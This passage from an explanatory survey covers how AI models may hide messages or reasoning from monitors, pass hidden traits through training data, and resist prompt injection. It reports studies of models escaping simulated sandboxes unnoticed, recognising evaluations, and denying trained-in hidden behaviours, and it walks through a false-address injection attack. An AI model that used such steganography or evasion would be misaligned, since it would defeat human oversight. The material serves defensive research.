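The gap can also show whether an existing paraphraser works. In the loan-summary experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a trusted reader on 1,500 summaries with no planted signal. It predicted the loan decision correctly 68% of the time, about as well as was possible from the applicants' finances. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the model trained on each signal and this reader, before and after paraphrasing.

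| Signal (English applicants / Welsh applicants) | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / in lower case | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered list / dashes | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" / "job" | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active / passive sentences | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral report / sceptical report with invented risk categories | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Education and job as strengths / as weaknesses | 28 | 29 | 30 |

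All six signals produced a clear gap before paraphrasing. The gaps for the two signals that depend on meaning, in the bottom rows, barely changed under either instruction. Where the gap is negative, the model trained on the signal did worse than the trusted reader after paraphrasing, probably because it relied on a cue that the paraphraser had removed or scrambled. The trusted reader's own accuracy moved by less than 3 points, so almost all of the change came from the model trained on the signal.

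Two of the larger accuracy gaps reflect both how the summaries helped the intended reader and how they misled the trusted one. Summaries with capital or lower-case headings were also longer and more analytical than those the trusted reader had learned from, which confused it. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut that gap from 52 points to about 35. The same step did not help with the summaries that used invented risk categories. These contained false warnings, such as missing credit histories, which the intended reader had learned to ignore but the trusted reader treated as real.

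The measure deliberately excludes influence that any reader can detect. In a separate loan experiment, a model learned to write more positive summaries for one group of applicants than for the other. Its base model, acting as the trusted reader, predicted the biased decisions just as accurately from the summaries, at 88%. Because any reader could detect the difference in tone, there was no positive gap, and a developer who relied on the gap alone would miss that the decisions were unfair.

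### Reasoning that the model never writes down

All these tests compare texts or what readers get from them, so none can detect a calculation that takes place inside the model and leaves no trace in its writing. Rewording the text would remove none of that calculation, and both readers would gain equally from the text. In Anthropic's test, the original and paraphrased reasoning would both lack its steps, so equal results would not rule out hidden thinking.

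Models have become much better at such unwritten reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by having models solve maths problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

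This also makes the steganographic gap harder to measure. Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of problems right without written reasoning and 90% with it. A code in the reasoning could then account for up to 50 points of that score. If a newer model gets 85% right without written reasoning, only 5 points remain, and a small error in either score can obscure the gap. Testers can switch to harder problems that still require writing, but they then learn little about the easier tasks that the model can now do without it.

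Part of the improvement seems to come from better training in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so usually makes models more capable, so they can't easily avoid increasing unwritten reasoning too. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

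OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve its unwritten reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times and so can do more calculation before it writes the next word. Draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

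Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning. When AISI told models to omit particular content, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the tests don't show how often they do this unprompted. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen this kind of control. Text written by other models can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it.

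Any method that needs the model's honest effort has a further problem if the model can recognise a test. 凤凰网科技 reported that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, though it didn't necessarily change its behaviour each time. A model that wanted to close a steganographic gap by scoring badly would first need to recognise the test, and current models often suspect one.

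Watching only a model's actions is not a dependable substitute for checking its reasoning. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, which is also where there is the most written reasoning to test.

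Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning reveals more about its eventual output. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to please or evade a particular one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. A model trained this way can still reason without writing the reasoning down.

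## A trusted model writes the opening words of each reasoning step

In the paraphrasing experiments, the signals that depended on meaning survived best, because paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning. For example, a model can solve x² − 6x + 8 = 0 by factoring, completing the square, using the quadratic formula or plotting the curve, and every method gives the answers 2 and 4. If the model is free to use any of the four, its choice can carry two bits. A paraphraser can change every word of a solution that completes the square, but the new version will still complete the square, so a receiver who knows what that method stands for can still read the message.

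A text's entropy, its total free choice, splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

The second part is the freedom left in the wording once the meaning is fixed. A perfect paraphraser makes all of these wording choices itself and leaves the first part unchanged. If the solution also has 30 places where either of two words would do, it can carry 32 bits before paraphrasing and two afterwards. At two bits each, 64 such problems could carry a 128-bit encryption key. A paraphraser could switch to another method, but it would then be solving the problem itself, which it may be too weak to do.

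*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls this agentic steganography, because the message lies in what a model decides to do, such as which algorithm to implement or which story to write. A model can also learn such a code without being given one. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning led a model to signal an applicant's nationality through which details its loan summary covered and how favourable it sounded.

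Zhou and May based one of their codes on whether a step of reasoning mentioned a way the current approach could fail. After paraphrasing, a receiver recovered 30% to 99% of these messages in full, depending on the model and question type. The top of that range corresponds to about 4.3 bits per answer. A different model could usually decode the messages about as well as the one that wrote them, so the receiver needs the code but not a copy of the sender. Forbidding written reasoning would close this route, but in their test it lowered the models' accuracy by 20 to 33 percentage points on science questions and 28 to 43 on maths.

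### How the hand overrides the brain

Krzyzanowski and colleagues propose changing the choice itself, before the stronger model acts on it. They divide the work between a strong model that the developer can't fully trust, called the brain, and a small trusted model, called the hand. The system must guarantee that the hand has not seen the secret that the brain might want to send. The two models then take turns:

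1. The brain reasons until it reaches a decision point, where the next step could go several ways.
2. The hand writes the first k tokens (words or pieces of words) of that step.
3. The brain continues from those words until the next decision point.

This works because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including text that another model wrote. If a step already begins "Complete the square by", the most likely continuation completes the square. Even if the brain would have factored the expression to send a particular pair of bits, the receiver sees the hand's choice of method, which doesn't depend on the secret.

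The trusted model's choice of opening words can't contain more information about the secret than its input does. If the input contains none, the choice can't reveal any, even if the model knows the code. A paraphraser is a weaker safeguard because it sees the hidden message, so it must be unable or unwilling to copy it.

The protocol leaves most of the wording to the brain, so word choices after the opening can still carry information. To block both routes, a developer would have to paraphrase the finished text as well. The developer also has to be able to pause the brain and insert words into its reasoning, so the protocol doesn't work with models that return only finished answers.

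### Results on four test models

Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested the idea on four model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. Math hides its message in the strategy it uses on the hardest problems in the MATH set. Perspective hides it in the point of view of a summary, Code in the choice of algorithm for a Python program, and Writing in the narrative mode of a short story. Math is an artificial construction that let the researchers measure hidden capacity exactly. The other three are small open language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, that the researchers trained to use these codes. Paraphrasing did not remove the code in any case they could measure.

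On Math, the protocol cut hidden capacity from 2.13 bits per decision point to 0.08, with a task accuracy of 0.96. The original figure is equivalent to a free choice among four or five equally likely strategies. Sending a 128-bit key would take 61 decision points without the protocol and 1,600 with it. The result held across four different hands and five clustering thresholds, which set how similar two solutions must be to count as the same strategy. It therefore probably doesn't depend on one particular way of sorting solutions.

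This is a large reduction, but it comes from a synthetic model whose code the researchers knew. The result is weaker evidence of how a capable language model would react to an opening that conflicted with its goals.

The evidence from the three trained models is much weaker. Krzyzanowski and colleagues report a minor loss of accuracy and a positive bit error rate, which means only that the receiver got some of the bits wrong. If each choice carries one bit and the errors are independent, Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives a capacity of 0.92 bits per choice at an error rate of 1% and 0.53 at 10%. Capacity reaches zero only at 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

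Having a trusted model write the opening words disrupts codes that real language models have learned, but a positive error rate doesn't show that this comes close to removing them. A sender who expects 10% of the bits to be wrong can add redundancy and still deliver a 128-bit key in about 240 choices.

### When the brain ignores the opening

The trusted model's opening words influence the model that continues the step, but they don't determine what it writes. For example, if the opening words are about completing the square, the second model can write that factoring would be quicker and then factor instead.

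Suppose the hand picks one of the four methods at random, and the brain overrides it with its own choice one time in five. The final method then matches the brain's choice 40% of the time, because the hand picks the same method in a quarter of the remaining cases. Each of the other three methods appears 20% of the time. If the receiver can't tell which steps the brain overrode, the capacity is only about 0.08 bits per step. The figure for Math is the same, so a leak that low is compatible with a brain that overrides the hand fairly often.

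The leak grows if the receiver can tell which steps depart from their openings, for example because the text visibly changes course. Each of those steps then delivers its full two bits, and the average rises to 0.4 bits. A developer could discard any such step and have the brain rewrite it, but would need a reliable way to detect the departure.

The length of the opening matters for the same reason. If k is zero, the brain writes alone, and if k covers the whole step, the hand writes everything and the brain's ability is wasted. In between, the opening has to be long enough to settle the choice. The single word "Factor" settles the method for solving an equation, but "To solve this equation, we" leaves it open. In a program, the choice of algorithm may not show until several lines in. Any fixed k will be too short for some steps and longer than necessary for others.

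### What the hand reads

To write a sensible opening for the fifth step of a solution, the trusted model probably has to read the first four steps, which the untrusted model mostly wrote. If the untrusted model's last remark makes one method look attractive, a helpful trusted model may choose that method. Its choice then depends on the untrusted model's secret, even though it has no access to that secret. Paraphrasing the earlier steps would not reliably solve this, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, which is what influences the choice. The trusted model could choose its openings from the original problem alone, but by the fifth step they would often make no sense.

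Keeping the secret from the hand can also be difficult in ordinary work. Suppose the brain tries to leak a confidential price from a file that both models need for the task. The hand has then read the price too, so the developer has to trust that the hand hasn't learned the code or won't use it, which is the same kind of trust that a paraphraser requires.

### Finding every free choice

The trusted model overrides only the choices where it steps in. A step that follows the trusted model's method can still end with an optional check, and Zhou and May's results show that such optional habits can carry messages. If the method carries two bits and the presence or absence of a check carries one, fixing the method leaves one bit out of three. Zhou and May also hid three messages in the same reasoning at once. The less robust messages had bit error rates of 30% to 46% in several tests, but on the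 stronger models the most robust message kept much of its capacity.

A defence can lose nearly all its value if it rewrites too few answers. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages in the choice of synonyms in answers from two small open models. A program that rewrote every answer prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. When a detector set to raise few false alarms chose which answers to rewrite, the program prevented full recovery of only one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 answers that contained no hidden message. An attacker who could switch between hiding methods recovered more bits, but the gains were not statistically significant.

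Those messages depended on wording, so the figures don't apply directly to the hand and brain. But a system that relies on a detector to find the decision points would have the same weakness. The hand could step in at every sentence, which would be safer against leaks, but it would also replace many choices where the brain's judgement was useful.

For some choices, a short program can replace the trusted model. If an agent chooses the order in which it pays five invoices, that order can carry about 6.9 bits of information, since there are 120 possible orders. The company can remove all of that information by having its software sort the payments by invoice number. The trusted model is useful mainly where nobody can list the options in advance.

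### When only the stronger model can see which method works

If only one of the four methods works on a problem, and the receiver knows this, the brain reveals nothing by using it. But a weaker hand may not be able to recognise such problems.

A trusted model that imposes a method on each step will sometimes choose one that doesn't work, and the errors add up. If it opens each step with a workable method 99% of the time, it gets through ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 35%. Letting the untrusted model reject bad openings could rescue many of these solutions. But it could then also reject workable openings to encode a message, and the trusted model could not distinguish these from rejections of bad openings. With four workable methods per step, a free choice can carry two bits, so a trusted model that gives way on half of the steps lets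 through up to one bit per step on average.

The maths test probably understates this problem, because competition problems often have standard methods that a small model can name. In research, finding the method may be most of the work, and it is the main reason to use the stronger model. A paraphraser keeps the stronger model's choice of method, along with any message that choice carries. When the trusted model writes the opening words, it removes the message by choosing the method itself, although it is less able to choose well.

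As a compromise, the brain could propose several methods and the system could draw one at random. If there are four methods that all work and the receiver sees only the one used, asking for two proposals instead of one cuts the channel's capacity from two bits to one, and asking for three cuts it to about 0.42. The system would have to keep the rejected proposals out of the transcript, because the brain could also encode information in which methods it lists. The proposals would also have to be real alternatives. Otherwise, the brain could pair the method it wants with one it knows will fail, and it would always get the method it wants if the system allows a second draw after a failure.

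## Filtering and rewriting training data written by a model

Developers also use model output as training data for other models. Distillation, which Anthropic used to test written reasoning for a hidden code, is a common way to pass the skills of a large model, the teacher, on to a cheaper one, the student. In the simplest version, the student is trained only on the teacher's finished text. Training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce that text. Other versions also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to words it did not write, which passes on more information.

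*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model can pick up a bad trait from the model that wrote its training data, even after every example that shows the trait has been deleted and the remaining text consists entirely of numbers.

### A preference passed on through numbers

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Tell one copy of a model, in its standing instructions, that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
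2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl instructions, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

Student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release on the published study, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers in general does not explain the preference.

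Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and with written reasoning about maths. They also used a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its students gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when they kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

The effect has been reproduced, but it varies by trait and model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment on smaller open models, with 10,000 lists per student. One student, whose teacher was told to love Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The preference fell for a few animals, and one of the three models, Ministral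 8B, hardly changed. The evidence is also weaker for dangerous traits than for favourite animals. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment between models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and a student model start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. A change that makes the teacher favour owls also slightly alters how it continues a list of numbers, and a student that adjusts its weights to match those numbers partly repeats the change.

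A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its preference for owls is a, and its answer to a number question is a + b. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, so its number answer also becomes 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is then trained only to give that number answer, which raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student's preference for owls is now 0.5, although its training included no questions about owls.

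Suppose another student starts with a = 0 and b = 3. Its number answer is 3, so training lowers both weights by 1 to reach the teacher's answer. Its liking for owls falls to −1, so the same training on numbers has moved it in the opposite direction.

The theorem covers a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but in the owl experiment the teacher differs from the student only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these instructions act roughly like a constant vector added to the model's internal activations, and that training on the teacher's output builds a similar shift into the student.

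The early results across different base models fit the theorem. Training on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other through their outputs, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same limit for a skill, counting letters. A student with the teacher's base model reached 59.8% accuracy in one setup, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, though it could learn the task well when trained on it directly.

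Using a different base model still does not guarantee that nothing transfers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports small but statistically detectable transfer through numbers between small models with different starting weights, and even between different architectures. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between different base models.

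### Reading the data and training on them

Cloud and colleagues searched the data by hand and with language models, but neither method reliably found the trait. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at picking out those linked to a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher model's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

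A reader can learn almost nothing about any one list from a difference that small, but training can add up thousands of slight differences in the same direction. A filter that checks examples one at a time can therefore approve every one and miss a signal in the whole set, as *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) points out. The filter might even create the signal if the trait affects which examples pass.

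A stricter format does not solve the problem. A list of ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry about 100 bits, and a list of ten single digits about 33. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected the shorter numbers to weaken the transfer of the teacher's preference for an animal, but the transfer grew stronger for nearly every animal. They suggest that a small set of symbols concentrates the preference. The hidden capacity of each list is a poor guide here, since even at 33 bits per list, 10,000 lists can carry about 330,000 bits.

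Typed messages, which allow only fields such as numbers and fixed choices, protect a program that acts on them but not a model that trains on them. Suppose the company that pays Harrow Paper trains a small bookkeeping model on its payment agent's old records. If the agent made up the reference codes, those codes could pass its traits to the new model, particularly if both were built from the same base model. Amounts that a program copied from purchase orders are safer because the agent did not choose them.

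Whether a student model picks up a teacher's preference depends on the training method as well as the data. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a rank-1 adapter, a very restricted change to the weights. With 500,000 lists, the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference for cats. The researchers picked the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so ordinary training might show less. Even so, a developer who tests a dataset with one training method can't assume that the dataset is safe with another.

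Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data written to cause harm can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Who does the rewriting

A list of random numbers has no meaning to preserve, so a developer can throw it away and have a trusted model write another. Useful training text is harder to replace, because the student model is supposed to learn from its content. Rewriting the text keeps that content, but the rewriter's choices of wording can pass on the rewriter's own traits.

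In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) isolated this risk. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a favourite animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 neutral sentences on subjects such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal, then trained a student, another copy of the model, on the rest. Students named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when the paraphraser favoured dolphins than when it was neutral. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for two other animals, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

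The preference transferred even when the sentences contradicted it. When a model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, its student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often. When a neutral model paraphrased the same insults, its student showed no significant change. Blank and colleagues replicated the transfer through paraphrases with a different model and a preference for tigers. A developer therefore can't rely on a suspect model, or a copy with the same trait, to clean up its own training data.

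An unrelated rewriter does better but may not remove everything. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer in datasets that carried a hidden preference for a religion, a politician or a country. Across eight combinations of target and student model, the student models named the target in 36% of answers on average, compared with 58% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. The rate fell in seven combinations and rose in one.

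These preferences also passed easily between unrelated base models, which suggests a different kind of signal from the one in the number lists. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify. Such traces are likely to survive paraphrasing, as the signals carried by meaning did in the loan summaries. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* similarly reports that the influence people find hardest to detect is also the hardest to transfer.

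The student can also do the rewriting itself. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested this with a teacher that was better at maths than the student but had a favourite animal. The training data mixed maths solutions with ordinary chat, and filters had removed visible references to the animal. The student, a Llama model, then rewrote different parts of the data before training on them.

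| What the student rewrote | Preference for the teacher's animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Questions only | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Each answer as a whole | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting whole answers removed most of the preference but also much of what the student was meant to learn. Llama often shortened long solutions, which probably removed useful reasoning. Rewriting the answers in smaller pieces avoided most of that loss and still removed about two thirds of the preference. For a developer with real doubts about the teacher, this is the most attractive result in the table. However, an animal preference is a much simpler trait than a hidden aim.

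Rewording only the questions has almost no downside, because it leaves the teacher's answers intact, but the benefit is unreliable. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the standard instructions around each maths problem, and students still acquired the teacher's preference in many of the tests.

These studies differ in their traits, data and base models as well as in the rewriter, so their figures do not show that a student is a better rewriter than an unrelated model. Gisler and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they changed only the paraphraser's instructions.

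### Changing the training instead of the text

Some of the best results came from leaving the teacher's text unchanged. Prasanna and colleagues trained one student on 16,000 examples once each and another on 1,000 examples 16 times each. The preference fell from 34% in the first student to 2% in the second, with no loss in maths. A student that sees the same few examples repeatedly may memorise their wording instead of learning the pattern behind them. Feng and colleagues similarly found that new examples strengthened the transfer far more than repeated ones. Prasanna and colleagues are unsure whether repeating examples would work for more complex traits.

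Yanagisawa and colleagues instead penalised the student for departing from its original word probabilities, most heavily at the start of training. When students learned from maths reasoning, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The average gain in maths accuracy fell slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2. However, Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties meant to keep a model close to its starting point made the transfer stronger, so a developer would need to test the particular penalty they plan to use.

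Training a second model on a model's answers can also expose hidden behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues took 14 models that earlier researchers had trained to deny their hidden behaviours, such as a subtle bias towards Russia's interests. They then trained student models on these models' answers to ordinary requests. When given instructions that pressed for disclosure, the original models admitted the behaviour in 22% of answers on average. Students with the same base model admitted it in 65% at the point in training when the rate was highest. The students apparently learned about the behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it.

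A developer could train a disposable student model on suspect data and question it before using the data for anything else. The student would need the right base model, since smaller students with a different base confessed to hidden behaviour in only 18% of answers. False confessions are also a problem. When an auditing model read 50 answers from a student whose teacher had no hidden behaviour, it correctly concluded that there was none in only 18% of trials.

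## Planning with values the planner cannot read

Even after filtering or paraphrasing, a model still reads or trains on some version of the untrusted text. An agent can sometimes avoid this by using text without reading it. For example, software needs an email's content to forward it, but the model that chooses the actions only needs the information that there is an email to forward.

In designs built on this idea, the planner is the model that chooses the actions, and it does not read untrusted material. It works with opaque variables, which are named containers whose content it can pass on but cannot read.

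### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot call tools, and Willison assumes an attacker might take control of it at any time. The program, called the controller, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

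When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works in three steps:

1. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it in a variable, VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary in VAR2.
3. The planner writes a reply that contains the name VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary in its place.

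The planner sees only the names of the two variables. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mailbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything and can only write a misleading summary. Willison allows one exception to this separation, which is that the quarantined model may send the planner a category from a fixed list if the controller first checks that the answer is on the list.

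Willison called this solution "pretty bad". A misleading summary can still trick the user, for instance into pasting private data into an attacker's website. The split also makes assistants harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection.

Plan-then-execute is a simpler design with the same aim. The planner fixes its list of actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Like the Dual LLM pattern, this provides control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan. How much this helps depends on which actions are already in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could still get an assistant limited to finding and moving files to copy sensitive ones to a public network drive.

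### A false address in the meeting notes

Hiding a value from the planner does nothing to make the value correct. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated this flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. The planner chooses five actions:

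1. Find the notes of the meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document.
3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker has put a false address in the notes, or an instruction that makes the quarantined model return one. The planner still carries out exactly these five actions, and the document goes to the attacker. The planner can't detect the change because it never reads the address.

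The attacker has added nothing to the plan, so control-flow integrity is intact. The plan lacks data-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted data cannot determine which branch runs or set the critical values of an action, in this case the recipient.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, treat planted instructions and planted false data as separate attacks. Their system, PFI, hides untrusted values from the planner and alerts the user when one of those values is about to reach a sensitive action. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. PFI completed 62% of the tasks while resisting every attack. A similar agent that hid values but raised no alerts managed 40%, partly because false data got through and partly because it could not follow instructions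 in a document even when the user wanted it to. The researchers counted an alert as a successful defence, although a hurried user might approve the action anyway.

### CaMeL turns the request into a program

A fixed list of actions can't easily handle a request such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week", because the number of emails isn't known when the planner writes the list. A program can handle it by repeating a step for each name it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design code-then-execute. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known example, and it also addresses the problem of Bob's address.

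CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program would fetch the notes, call the quarantined model to extract the two values, fetch the document and send it. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. The address came from the notes, so if the notes are untrusted, the address is too.

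The interpreter stores this information in capabilities, which in CaMeL are tags on each value that record its source and who may read it. Before each call, it checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, the policy always lets the program read an email but lets it send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unfamiliar, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message.

The false address would therefore trigger a question to the user. Bob's real address would too if the assistant had found it only in the notes, because the tags record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies.

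CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the planner then sees the request but not the user's notes or emails.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half its rate without the checks.

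Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what the attack required. In 97, the attack needed an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. Writing the plan before reading the data is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attacker needed, so the defence depended on checking the values.

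Two attacks from the larger group succeeded when CaMeL's checks were off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the planner had written a program that could carry out whichever action the file named, which gave an attacker almost as much freedom as having no plan.

### Labels for trust and for readers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner look at data more freely and tracks that data more strictly to keep this safe. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. Information-flow control, the practice of tracking such labels through a computer system, dates from the 1970s.

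When an agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES also combines their labels. The result is trusted only if both pieces are trusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, suppose that A, B and C may read a sales report, and that B, C and D may read a customer's email. A summary of the two is open only to B and C:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If the report is trusted (T) and the email is untrusted (U), the full calculation is:

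(T, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (U, {B, C, D}) = (U, {B, C})

The symbol ⊔ means "combine the labels". Combining can make a label more restrictive but never less, so a mix of untrusted and trusted text is still untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so FIDES assumes that all of them did. It keeps a label for the planner's context, which is everything the planner has read so far, and applies that label to whatever the planner writes next. If the planner reads one untrusted email, its context and every action it proposes afterwards are labeled untrusted.

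### Hiding only what would restrict the planner

FIDES avoids this by comparing the label of each part of a tool's result with the context's label. It hides a part in a variable only if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive, and the planner can read the rest. In a list of bank transactions, for instance, the planner may see the dates and amounts, which the bank supplies, while the descriptions stay hidden because outsiders can write them.

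Selective hiding is as secure as hiding everything and gives the planner more information, but the planner may still guess at values it can't read. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading any description. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the policy allowed the change.

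Just before a tool call, FIDES replaces each variable with its contents, and each value keeps its own label. The decision to send an email can therefore be trusted even if the text of the email is not. A policy can require a trusted recipient but allow a message that quotes an untrusted web page.

If the planner needs the contents of a variable, it can open the variable. Its context then takes on the variable's label, which limits what the planner may do afterwards. A less restrictive option is to have the quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format, such as yes or no, so that the planner opens only the answer.

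To support this, FIDES adds a data type to the label. A yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email is still untrusted, but its label also records that it can carry at most one bit. A policy can let the planner act on that bit but not on untrusted free text, which has no such limit. The attacker may still control the bit, but one bit is too little to hold an instruction. Some systems go further and let only typed messages reach the planner.

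### Two checks before each call

FIDES can apply two policies before it runs a call. The first allows consequential actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, only if the decision to act and all the values in the call are trusted. The second allows the agent to send information only if every recipient has permission to read it. In the earlier example, the agent could send the summary to B, but not to B and D together.

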